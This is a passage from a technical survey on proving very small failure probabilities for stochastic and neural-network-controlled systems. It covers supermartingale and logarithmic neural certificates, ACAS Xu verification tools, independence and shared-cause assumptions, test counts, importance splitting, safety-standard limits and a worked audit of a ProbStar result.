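| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 5 | 0.12 | 14 s |
| Fourth-order system | 4 | 3 | 5.4×10^-4 | 22 min |

Four of the bounds are below 10^-6, but at least two concern events that are practically impossible. In the three-room system, the unheated rooms start at 17 to 18°C and cool towards 10°C, with noise of about a hundredth of a degree per step. Failure requires all three to reach 29°C within 15 minutes. In the two-tank system, both levels would have to rise from about 2 to 9 in five steps, which is hundreds of standard deviations above their expected course. These examples don't show how the method performs when the true probability is just below the threshold.

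The proof also covers a run only while the run stays in the region where the software checked the growth condition. For the three rooms, this region starts at 17°C, and almost every run cools below that within the three steps. The bound therefore doesn't cover failures after a run leaves the region, although such failures are hardly plausible here.

The one-room examples seem to contain a misprint. In discrete time, under the printed equation, a room at 20°C drops to about 1°C in one step, which is well inside the unsafe range. If the heat-loss factor is 0.06 instead of the printed 0.6, the room stays near 20°C and the bound is believable.

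Rounding is also a concern, because numerical optimisers typically accept a constraint that fails by a relative amount of around 10^-8. In these examples λ is 10, so the error would be about 10^-7, as large as the printed c for the discrete-time room. A proof at this level needs an exact check of the final polynomials, like the certificate checks for finite models. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) points to newer, more numerically stable solvers and to methods for certifying sum-of-squares results.

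The choice of polynomial affects the bound as much here as in the worked example. When PRoTECT accepted any valid barrier function for the discrete-time room, the bound was 0.77. When it fixed λ at 10 and minimised the other two constants, the bound fell to 9.4×10^-8 in about the same computing time. A high bound from a barrier function is therefore weak evidence that the system is dangerous.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

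If c is 0, the bound becomes γ/λ and no longer depends on the horizon. The function's expected value then never rises, so its values along a run form a supermartingale. No useful function of this kind exists for the room, because normally distributed noise will eventually push x past any limit. But many tasks end when the system reaches a target, and failures after that don't count.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for such tasks, the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that a system reaches its target without first entering the unsafe set with probability at least ρ, a function V must meet four conditions:

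1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe set.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is no more than 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount ε > 0 at each step.

For a run to enter the unsafe set, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ). A standard result on supermartingales limits the probability of this to 1 − ρ, the ratio of the two values. Because V can't be negative, its expected value can't keep falling by ε forever, so with probability 1 the run either reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ). The method can't prove ρ = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because V would have to be infinite there.

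For ρ = 0.999999, V must be at least a million in the unsafe set. The resulting bound on the probability of failure would be 10^-6 for the whole task, however many steps it takes.

### Training and checking a neural certificate

Sum-of-squares methods need polynomial equations, so they can't directly handle a typical neural controller. Žikelić and colleagues use a second neural network as V and find it by repeatedly training and checking it. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this method.

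1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a controller, without any guarantee.
2. The learner trains the certificate network to meet the conditions at sampled states, and adjusts the controller at the same time.
3. The verifier covers the state space with cells and tries to prove that the conditions hold throughout each one.
4. If a cell fails, the verifier looks at its centre. A centre that breaks a condition shows that the certificate is wrong, and the verifier sends the failing states back to the learner as counterexamples. If no centre breaks a condition, the verifier divides the failing cells into smaller ones and tries again.
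5. The loop ends when every cell passes.

Only the verifier has to be correct, so poor training can waste time but can't produce a false proof. But the loop may change the controller, so the certificate applies to the adjusted controller and may not apply to the one the user supplied.

The verifier only checks a one-step inequality in each cell. Once all the cells pass, the bound is exactly 1 − ρ. Cells that are too large cause the proof to fail but don't loosen the bound, unlike in an interval MDP, where errors build up over the horizon.

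### Why a 10^-6 threshold makes ordinary certificates hard to check

The verifier calculates the expected fall in V at the centre of each cell, then checks whether V could be expected to rise elsewhere in the cell. The check uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can change per unit of distance. This constant, K, combines the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system's equations and the controller. A cell passes if the expected fall at its centre is more than K times the cell size.

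To certify a probability of 99.9999 per cent, the certificate function V must rise from at most 1 on the starting set to at least a million on the unsafe set. If the sets are 0.5 apart, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least about two million. V can't go below 0, so its expected fall from a starting state is at most 1. The grid check requires that fall to exceed K times the cell width. Even if the equations and the controller don't raise K above the Lipschitz constant of V, the cells around the start must be narrower than 5×10^-7. In two dimensions, a starting area measuring 0.1 by 0.1 would need at least 40 billion of them.

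For a requirement of 99 per cent, V only has to reach 100. The same calculation then allows cells about 0.005 wide, and 400 of them cover the starting area.

### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the network's output only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, and a Lipschitz constant of 28 can be enough over the same distance of 0.5. If the logarithm falls by 0.1 per step, cells 0.0036 wide are small enough, and fewer than 800 of them cover the starting area.

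If the logarithm of V varies by at most 0.02 within a cell, V varies by at most about 2 per cent there, whether V is 1 or 500,000. The verifier can therefore allow for large absolute changes in V near the unsafe set without applying the same allowance at the start.

The verifier still has to average V itself, because an average of logarithms would hide rare, large increases in V. Suppose the logarithm is now 0, and at the next step it jumps to 10 with probability 0.001 and otherwise falls to −1. Its average falls to about −0.99, which looks safe. But V is about 22,000 after the jump, so the average of V rises from 1 to about 22. The logarithm of this average is 3.1, so the state correctly fails the check.

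Badings and colleagues also found a better way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. Calculating the smallest valid constant is intractable for large networks, so earlier verifiers multiplied together a bound for each layer. This assumes that every layer amplifies its input as much as possible along the same path. The new method accounts for how much each neuron affects later layers. On a small example network, the old method gives 10 and the new one gives 4, which is the exact value. The new method takes 0.2 seconds on the networks in the experiments. A specialised solver took 0.5 seconds to produce a first bound that was on average 40 per cent larger, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller bound than the new method's.

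### Guarantees of 99.9999 per cent

With both improvements, Badings and colleagues certified a success probability of 99.9999 per cent, or a failure probability of at most 10^-6, with no time limit, on all four of their two-variable benchmarks and one of their two three-variable benchmarks. The controller and certificate networks each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The computer had a high-end graphics card and 512 GB of memory.

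The table gives the highest threshold the method certified in each case. Each test used ten random seeds, and the times are averages. The time limit was 30 minutes, except in the preliminary four-variable test, whose successful runs took up to 90 minutes.

| Benchmark | Variables | Highest threshold | Time | Successful seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s | 10 of 10 |
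| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s | 9 of 10 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 10 of 10 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 10 of 10 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s | 10 of 10 |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s | 9 of 10 |
| Four-variable test | 4 | 99.99% | Up to 90 min | 5 of 10 |

They tested no threshold above 99.9999 per cent, so the method may be able to go further on the easier benchmarks. Raising the threshold had surprisingly little effect on the time. The linear system took 47 seconds at 80 per cent and 42 seconds at 99.9999 per cent, while the pendulum took 77 and 137 seconds respectively. Adding variables affected the time much more, as it does for grid tools.

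Both improvements were necessary. With neither, the method certified 99.9 per cent on the linear system, 80 per cent on the pendulum and collision avoidance, and no bound on the harder layout. Logarithms alone certified 99.9999 per cent on three of the two-variable benchmarks but only 99 per cent on the harder layout. Better Lipschitz limits alone never certified more than 99.99 per cent.

These controllers were unusually easy to verify, because their initial training penalised large Lipschitz constants. Badings and colleagues therefore repeated the two-variable tests with controllers trained without this penalty by four other reinforcement learning algorithms. Most combinations still reached 99.9999 per cent. But with one choice of training settings, the method couldn't reliably verify the pendulum controllers, and no single choice worked well on every benchmark. Controllers trained for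 longer tended to take slightly more time to verify.

The certificate also gives a separate bound for each state. From a state where the certificate's logarithm is −2, the failure probability is at most e^-2 × 10^-6, or 1.4×10^-7. A user who needs a margin below 10^-6 could restrict the starting set to such states.

The proof assumes bounded noise, which matters a great deal at this level because normally distributed noise is unbounded. Cutting the noise off at five standard deviations leaves out a probability of 5.7×10^-7 per step. Over ten steps this adds up to 5.7×10^-6, several times the failure probability that the certificate allows. Cutting it off at seven leaves out only 2.6×10^-12 per step, but the verifier then has to cover a wider range of noise.

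### Systems that move in continuous time

A physical system keeps moving between a controller's time steps and could briefly enter the unsafe set without any step recording it. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, developed neural certificates that exclude this. They replace the expected change per step with the expected rate of change at each instant. For a single variable with drift f and noise strength g, this rate is

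f × V′ + ½ × g² × V″,

where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives of V. If the rate is negative everywhere outside the target, the probability of reaching the unsafe set is again at most the starting value of V divided by its unsafe value. Neustroev and colleagues add a second pair of levels inside the target, which bounds the probability that the system leaves again after arriving.

For example, suppose a quantity x shrinks at rate x, with noise of strength 0.5x. It starts at 1, its target is any value near 0, and it fails if it reaches 10. With V = x², the expected rate of change of V is −1.75x², and the bound on the failure probability is 1/100. With V = x⁸, the rate is −8x⁸ + 7x⁸ = −x⁸, which is still negative, and the bound is 10^-8. The true probability is about 10^-9.

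This is geometric Brownian motion, the kind of system on which the grid tool AMYTISS gave an upper bound of 0.04 when the true probability was 10^-6. A well-chosen certificate proves a far smaller bound in one line. Finding such a certificate automatically is hard when nobody can solve the system by hand.

The automatic results are much weaker. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with that of Neustroev and colleagues. Kong, Escobar and colleagues calculate guaranteed bounds on V and its rate of change in every cell and train the network to remove any violation, instead of alternating between training and checking. When the total violation reaches zero, the proof is complete. The software splits the worst cells and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily.

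The table shows their results for a fixed target of 95 per cent.

| System | Earlier method | Cells | Kong and colleagues | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 129 s | 49,306 | 423 s | 9,227 |
| Brownian motion, 2 variables | 54 s | 92,911 | 14 s | 607 |
| Brownian motion, 3 variables | Out of memory | 434,186 | 11 min | 7,319 |
| Brownian motion, 4 variables | Not run | – | 71 min | 61,228 |
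| Brownian motion, 5 variables | Not run | – | 32 hours | 342,208 |

Kong and colleagues handle five variables, more than Badings and colleagues managed, but their 95 per cent bound allows a failure probability of 0.05. They don't use logarithms, so reaching 99.9999 per cent would mean raising the certificate's value in unsafe states from 20 to a million. Combining their training method with a logarithmic certificate seems an obvious next step, although the second derivatives would make the conditions more complicated.

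They also trained controllers and certificates together, again for a 95 per cent probability of success. The hardest case, which took 23 hours, was a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft that has to move safely from near-hover to forward flight. Every simulated run succeeded, so the true failure probability may be far below the certified bound of 0.05.

### High percentages that aren't certified bounds

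For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. With a million samples, this method took 94 seconds to give a success probability of 99.9994 per cent for a ten-variable system, which is a failure probability of 6 × 10^-6. This result holds only if the certificate's conditions are true everywhere, and the method shows, with confidence 1 − 10^-9, that they are true outside a small region.

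For the ten-variable system, the region could make up 0.013 per cent of the sampling distribution. If the samples are spread evenly, this could be a cube 41 per cent as wide as the domain along every axis, because 0.41^10 is about 0.00013. Many runs might pass through such a cube. Ten times as many samples would make the permitted volume ten times smaller, but the cube would still be about 32 per cent as wide as the domain.

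Kong and colleagues say this guarantee is weaker than the one from cells. A trained certificate also needs some kind of check, because in every one of their case studies the certificate violated at least one condition at a sampled state before the final adjustment of its last layer.

### Certificates that change over time

A single function must be valid at every step of a run, which can make its bound loose for short tasks. In the room example, the probability of failing within one more step is a different function of x from the probability of failing within two. A certificate that used the exact function for each number of remaining steps would give the true value of 7.2×10^-7, whereas the single function e^(34x²) gave a bound of 3.1×10^-5.

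Mazouz and colleagues search for such sequences with polynomials. Their certificates bound the probability of success from below, but each may overstate the true probability by a small allowance, which they subtract to get the final guarantee. The allowances are necessary because a polynomial can't be zero throughout an unsafe region without being zero everywhere. To meet a 10^-6 requirement, the allowances must total less than 10^-6.

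Using a separate polynomial for each of H steps multiplies the worst-case computation by about (H + 1)³, which is 1,331 for ten steps and about a million for a hundred. More variables also add terms to each polynomial. A degree-6 polynomial has up to 210 terms in four variables and 8,008 in ten, and this increase multiplies the worst-case computation by about 55,000.

In their benchmarks, Mazouz and colleagues found that several low-degree polynomials often balanced accuracy and computation better than one high-degree polynomial. They suggest solving for the steps one at a time rather than all together, which would avoid much of the extra computation.

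## Judging whether a bound meets a 10^-6 requirement on a realistic system

Most of the neural controllers in the previous section steered small benchmark systems with two or three variables. Researchers have also tried to bound failure probabilities for more realistic systems, several of them in aviation. The published intervals are much wider than 10^-6, and each model leaves out something that could matter more than the interval's width.

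### Collision-avoidance networks with random inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. The benchmark version has 45 neural networks, each with five inputs that describe an encounter and six layers of 50 neurons. Each network scores five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict". Property 2, a test condition, restricts how a network may rank that advisory in a certain range of encounters. Several tools bound the probability that a network breaks this restriction on a randomly drawn encounter.

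*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a tool that starts with a single box containing every input. The tool computes limits on the network's outputs over each box, and splits the box unless these limits show that all its inputs obey the property or all break it. As in GuBPI, the total probability of the boxes that certainly break the property is the lower bound on the probability of breaking it, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives the upper bound.

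The table shows their bounds for property 2 with uniformly distributed inputs, on a desktop computer without a graphics card.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4-9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

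The exact values come from another tool, which took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours on a faster computer. After an hour, even the narrowest interval is 0.0021 wide, 2,100 times the 10^-6 threshold. But the lower bounds on the probability of violating the property are all at least 800 times the threshold, so all three networks fail the requirement.

These certified bounds took surprisingly little time to compute. For network 4-3, branch and bound produced a certified upper bound of 2.92 per cent after 10 seconds, while ε-ProVe, a statistical tool, took 65 seconds to produce an upper bound of 3.61 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence.

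Sensor noise is often closer to a normal distribution than a uniform one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, tested property 2 with normally distributed inputs on nine of the networks. Their tool samples inputs near the border between safe and unsafe outputs to decide where to split. Its intervals were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes to compute. A basic branch-and-bound method that always halves a box along its longest side didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine.

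They also ran ProbStar, the method that Tran, Choi and colleagues describe in *StarV*. ProbStar follows the set of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and splits it wherever a neuron could switch on or off. Its intervals were 0.046 to 0.120 wide. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the intervals were much wider, from 0.08 to 0.65 for Li and colleagues' tool and from 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar.

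The stopping rule used by Li and colleagues prevents a 10^-6 result at these settings. On ACAS Xu, the tool stops once every undecided box has a probability of 10^-5 or less, so a single remaining box could have ten times the 10^-6 limit. An interval 0.015 wide means at least 1,500 such boxes remained.

All these experiments test a single decision by the network on one random input, without simulating how the aircraft move. A violation of property 2 doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the network might correct a bad advisory a second later. A series of advisories that each satisfy the property might also still end in a collision.

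### Models that include the aircraft's movement

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, model the whole encounter between two aircraft. Their networks are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that relies on a large lookup table. The networks approximate such a table using a thousandth of the storage. The bound is on the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

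The model has five variables: the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation (up to 40 seconds), and the previous advisory. As in the grid tools, the software divides the possible values into cells and assumes that each possible movement leads to the worst cell it could reach. A neural network verifier finds every advisory the network could give in each cell, and the model checker assumes the worst one. The result is therefore an upper bound for the model.

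The software uses small cells only near the borders between advisories. This cut the verifier's running time on the full model from an estimated 16,000 seconds to 656 on a single processor. The method suits networks that receive a few physical measurements, but Katz and colleagues say that it won't scale well to networks that receive images.

The simplifications are in how the aircraft move. Each second they have one of three vertical accelerations, and a countdown replaces the horizontal geometry. After an advisory to climb or descend, the aircraft accelerates the wrong way with probability 0.2 in each second. The model draws these errors independently, so the probability of eight wrong seconds in a row is 0.2^8, or about 2.6×10^-6.

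A pilot who misreads an advisory would probably keep going the wrong way for several seconds. If a fifth of pilots did so for all eight seconds, the probability would be 0.2, almost 80,000 times higher than if errors in each second were independent. A bound that is correct for the model could therefore be far too low for real aircraft, even though a 20 per cent error rate seems cautious.

Cameras add another difficulty because nobody has a mathematical description of every image a camera might record. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading error in degrees, and a controller steers the aircraft using these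 estimates.

They model this loop as a Markov chain. To keep the chain finite, they use a simple discrete model of the aircraft's movement and group TaxiNet's numerical outputs into a few classes. The chain also needs a probability for each way TaxiNet can misjudge the position, and these probabilities have to come from tests on images. The final guarantee is therefore statistical and applies only to conditions like those in the images. It also depends on how the chain treats repeated errors, since glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next.

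### Shared causes

Independence assumptions have the greatest effect in systems with backups. Suppose an aircraft has three height sensors and loses its height reading only if all three fail during a flight. If each fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the probability of losing all three is 0.01³, or 10^-6.

If the true figure for each sensor is instead 0.013, the probability of losing all three rises to 2.2×10^-6, because the 30 per cent error is multiplied in three times. A model checker given 0.01 would still return a bound of 10^-6, which is correct for that model.

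A shared cause of failure can matter more than either number. If ice blocks all three sensors on one flight in 100,000, that alone adds 10^-5 to the failure probability, ten times the limit. Adding a fourth sensor of the same kind would reduce the probability that all the sensors fail independently to 10^-8, but the total would stay at about 10^-5.

Engineers often describe this with the fraction of a component's failures that affect all its copies at once. If 1 per cent of the failures in this example are shared, they contribute 0.01 × 0.01, or 10^-4. Their contribution stays below 10^-6 only if fewer than one failure in 10,000 is shared. Nobody can show that by observing a few dozen failures, so the claim would have to rest on design features, such as sensors that work on different physical principles and have separate power supplies.

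The modeller has to add any shared cause to the model as an event of its own, because a more precise solver can't account for a cause the model leaves out. The ordinary methods then bound the shared cause's effect along with everything else.

### Carrying uncertain parameters into the bound

The modeller can give each uncertain probability as an interval and let the software find the worst case, as grid tools do with interval MDPs. If each of the three sensors fails with a probability between 0.008 and 0.013, the probability of losing all three lies between 5.1×10^-7 and 2.2×10^-6. This interval includes the 10^-6 limit, so the analysis can't show whether the system meets it. Reducing the solver's tolerance won't help, because the interval's width comes from the data.

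More data narrows the interval slowly. Suppose a manufacturer tests 1,000 sensors and 10 fail. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure probability is 0.0048 to 0.0183, which gives a range of 1.1×10^-7 to 6.1×10^-6 for the probability that all three sensors fail. With 100,000 tests and 1,000 failures, the range is about 8.3×10^-7 to 1.2×10^-6, which still includes 10^-6.

The calculation from the sensor interval to the system interval is certified, but the sensor interval holds only with 95 per cent confidence, so the final bound does too. If a model has 20 parameters, each with its own 95 per cent interval, the union bound on the chance that at least one interval is wrong is 100 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole set, each interval would need 99.75 per cent confidence, which would make it wider.

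As with GuBPI's interval arithmetic, the bounds can be too loose when the same unknown appears more than once. If a fault needs one part to fail and an identical one to work, its probability is p(1 − p), where p is each part's probability of failing. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, the fault's probability is between 0.24 and 0.25, but software that gives the two parts separate intervals gets 0.16 to 0.36. Keeping p as a single unknown throughout the calculation avoids this, but the resulting formulas can become very large.

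### How many tests would give the same assurance

Testing avoids many of these modelling problems, because the real system includes its own shared causes, but it requires many runs. If the true failure probability is 10^-6, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − 10^-6)^n, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3 million runs. A tester who sees no failures in 3 million runs can therefore claim "below 10^-6" with 95 per cent confidence. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to make the same claim.

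A system that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure probability is 5×10^-7, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. At 10^-7, the chance is 74 per cent.

Measuring the failure probability takes many more runs than showing that it is below the limit. An estimate based on k observed failures has a relative error of about 1.96/√k at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing that error to 10 per cent therefore takes 384 failures, or about 3.8×10^8 runs if the failure probability is 10^-6.

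This is practical if a run is one evaluation of a network, but not if it is a real encounter between aircraft. Tran and colleagues checked 10 million random inputs to an ACAS Xu network in under four minutes. At that speed, 3 million inputs would take about 67 seconds, less than most of the certified calculations above.

The confidence level also applies to actual use only if the runs resemble it. *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* warns that statistical methods may underestimate the effect of unlikely inputs that lead to undesired behaviour. For example, three million taxiing runs in dry weather provide little evidence of how the system behaves in snow, even if the stated confidence is high.

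### Importance splitting

Simulation can estimate the probability of a rare event with far fewer runs by concentrating on runs that come close to failure. In importance splitting, the user chooses a series of levels between normal operation and failure, such as decreasing distances between two aircraft. The software starts many runs, keeps those that reach the first level and continues several copies of each with new random events. It repeats this at every level. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that pass from each level to the next.

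Suppose a run must reach six levels in turn to go from normal flight to a collision, which is the sixth level, and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next. The collision probability is then 0.1^6, or 10^-6. If every run at a level has the same chance of reaching the next one, about 21,000 runs per level are enough for an estimate within 10 per cent. The total is about 125,000 partial runs, compared with 380 million complete ones.

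The saving depends on whether the levels match how failures develop. Suppose the same aircraft also has a shared fault, with probability 10^-5, that leads straight from normal flight to a collision. The true collision probability is then 1.1×10^-5. In about four out of five experiments, none of the first 21,000 runs contains the fault, so the estimate is about 10^-6, usually with a narrow confidence interval. In the remaining experiments, the estimate is several times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a user who runs the experiment once will probably get about one-eleventh of the true value.

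Abate and colleagues explain that SDCPN & IPS, a framework in the ARCH competition, was developed to assess the risk of mid-air collisions in new air traffic designs. It describes a large system as connected smaller parts and uses a method related to splitting to simulate rare events faster. In the 2021 competition, however, its developers applied it to a heated tank, a standard example from the safety literature, so the result gives no figure for air traffic.

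The Modest Toolset contains both kinds of method. Its simulator, modes, uses importance splitting and returns an estimate with a chosen error and confidence level. Another tool, prohver, returns guaranteed upper bounds by replacing continuous distributions with finite ones and then checking which states the system can reach. Abate and colleagues reported in 2025 that the tool hpnmg also offered splitting and chose the levels automatically. Choosing levels automatically removes some manual work, but the result is still an estimate from random runs and can't serve as a certificate, because no proof rules out failures that the runs missed.

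### Official limits and their units

Engineering standards state their limits per hour or per demand (an occasion on which a protective system has to act), so "below 10^-6" alone has no fixed meaning in them. The table gives the best-known figures from aviation guidance, from the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 (whose safety levels are called SILs), and from ISO 26262 for road vehicles (whose levels are called ASILs).

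| Framework | Category | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes, European and US guidance | Catastrophic failure | About 10^-9 per flight hour |
| Large aeroplanes, European and US guidance | Hazardous failure | About 10^-7 per flight hour |
| IEC 61508, continuous operation | SIL 4, the strictest | Below 10^-8 per hour |
| IEC 61508, continuous operation | SIL 2 | Below 10^-6 per hour |
| IEC 61508, rarely used protection | SIL 4, the strictest | Below 10^-4 per demand |
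| ISO 26262 | ASIL D, the strictest | Below 10^-8 per hour |

A bound of 10^-6 per hour is a thousand times too high for a catastrophic failure in an airliner, while a bound of 10^-6 per demand is a hundred times stricter than the highest safety level requires for rarely used protection systems. To convert between the two, an engineer needs to know how often demands occur. If a collision-avoidance system has to act once in every 1,000 flight hours and fails with probability 10^-6 each time, it contributes 10^-9 failures per flight hour.

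Testing alone can't establish the strictest limits. Showing a failure rate below 10^-9 per flight hour with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

These figures apply mainly to random hardware failures. For software errors, the same frameworks mostly set requirements for how developers specify, write and check the program. A certified probability that a neural network gives a bad output would be a new kind of evidence, and an engineer would have to agree with the regulator on how it counts towards the limit.

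### A worked audit of an ACAS Xu result

Suppose the requirement is that ACAS Xu network 1-6 violates property 2 with probability below 10^-6 per random input. Tran and colleagues report a violation probability of 9.07×10^-6 from ProbStar's exact mode, which looks close to the threshold.

The event is one decision on one input, so the result has no time horizon. If an aircraft consulted the network once a second during a 40-second encounter, the probability of at least one violation could be up to 40 times as high. The result also doesn't give a collision probability, because the model doesn't include the aircraft's movement.

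The network has five inputs and 300 neurons. ProbStar split the inputs into 376,352 pieces, of which 80,621 break the property. This took 21 minutes on 16 processor cores. The approximate mode drops pieces with a probability below 10^-5, which saves time but widens the interval.

| Calculation | Inputs in the analysed box | All inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mode | 9.07×10^-6 | 9.07×10^-6 to 0.0134 | 1,287 s |
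| Approximate mode | 3.88×10^-6 to 0.0538 | 3.88×10^-6 to 0.0673 | 228 s |

The inputs follow a normal distribution, but the tool analyses only a box that contains 98.6574 per cent of it, the probability that five independent normal variables all stay within three standard deviations of their means. The remaining 1.3426 per cent could all be violations, so the certified upper bound for all inputs can't be lower than that. To leave a probability of less than 10^-6 outside, the box would have to extend to at least 5.2 standard deviations in each direction, which would make its volume about 16 times as large.

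If the requirement applies only to inputs inside the box, the relevant figure is 9.07×10^-6, about nine times the limit. If that figure is right, the network fails under either reading of the requirement.

A simulation by Tran and colleagues gives good reason to doubt the exact mode's result. They also drew 10 million random samples and found four violations, for an estimated violation probability of 4×10^-7 and a 95 per cent upper limit of 9.2×10^-7. If the exact mode were right, the samples should contain about 91 violations, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be below 10^-30. The simulation therefore supports a probability below 10^-6, which the exact calculation contradicts. They can't both be right unless they used different input distributions.

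Another row of the same table points to a problem in the probability calculation. For network 1-7 and property 3, the exact mode found that every piece breaks the property, so the violation probability inside the box is 0.986574. The approximate mode gave an interval from 0.984972 to 0.985307, so its upper bound is too low by 0.0013, about 1,300 times a 10^-6 limit.

The weak point is most likely the step that computes each piece's probability. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines this as the probability that a set of normal variables satisfies a list of linear constraints. A simple formula exists when the piece is a box aligned with the distribution, but for a general piece in five dimensions, software has to integrate numerically. The 80,621 unsafe pieces have an average probability of 1.1×10^-10, so an error of that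 size in each one could account for the whole result. Without a proven limit on the integration error, the final number isn't a certified bound, and "exact" describes only how the tool splits the inputs.

Li and colleagues' results don't resolve the conflict. For the same network and property, their own tool puts the violation probability between 0 and 0.0153, which is compatible with every figure above. But when they ran ProbStar, it gave a lower bound of 0.0028, about 300 times the value from Tran and colleagues. The two groups may have used different input distributions.

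The input distribution would need checking even if the tools agreed. Real encounters are unlikely to have five independent, normally distributed inputs, since the speed and position of an approaching aircraft are related. At the 10^-6 level, the answer depends heavily on the tails of the distribution, where data are scarcest.

An engineer shouldn't accept this result as evidence that the network meets the requirement, or as proof that it doesn't. A next step that would take little computation is to draw another 10 million samples from the tool's own input distribution and record whether the network breaks the property on each sample and whether the sample lies in one of the 80,621 unsafe pieces. If the two records disagree, the tool has split the inputs wrongly. If they agree but the number of violations is again close to four, the error is in the integration.
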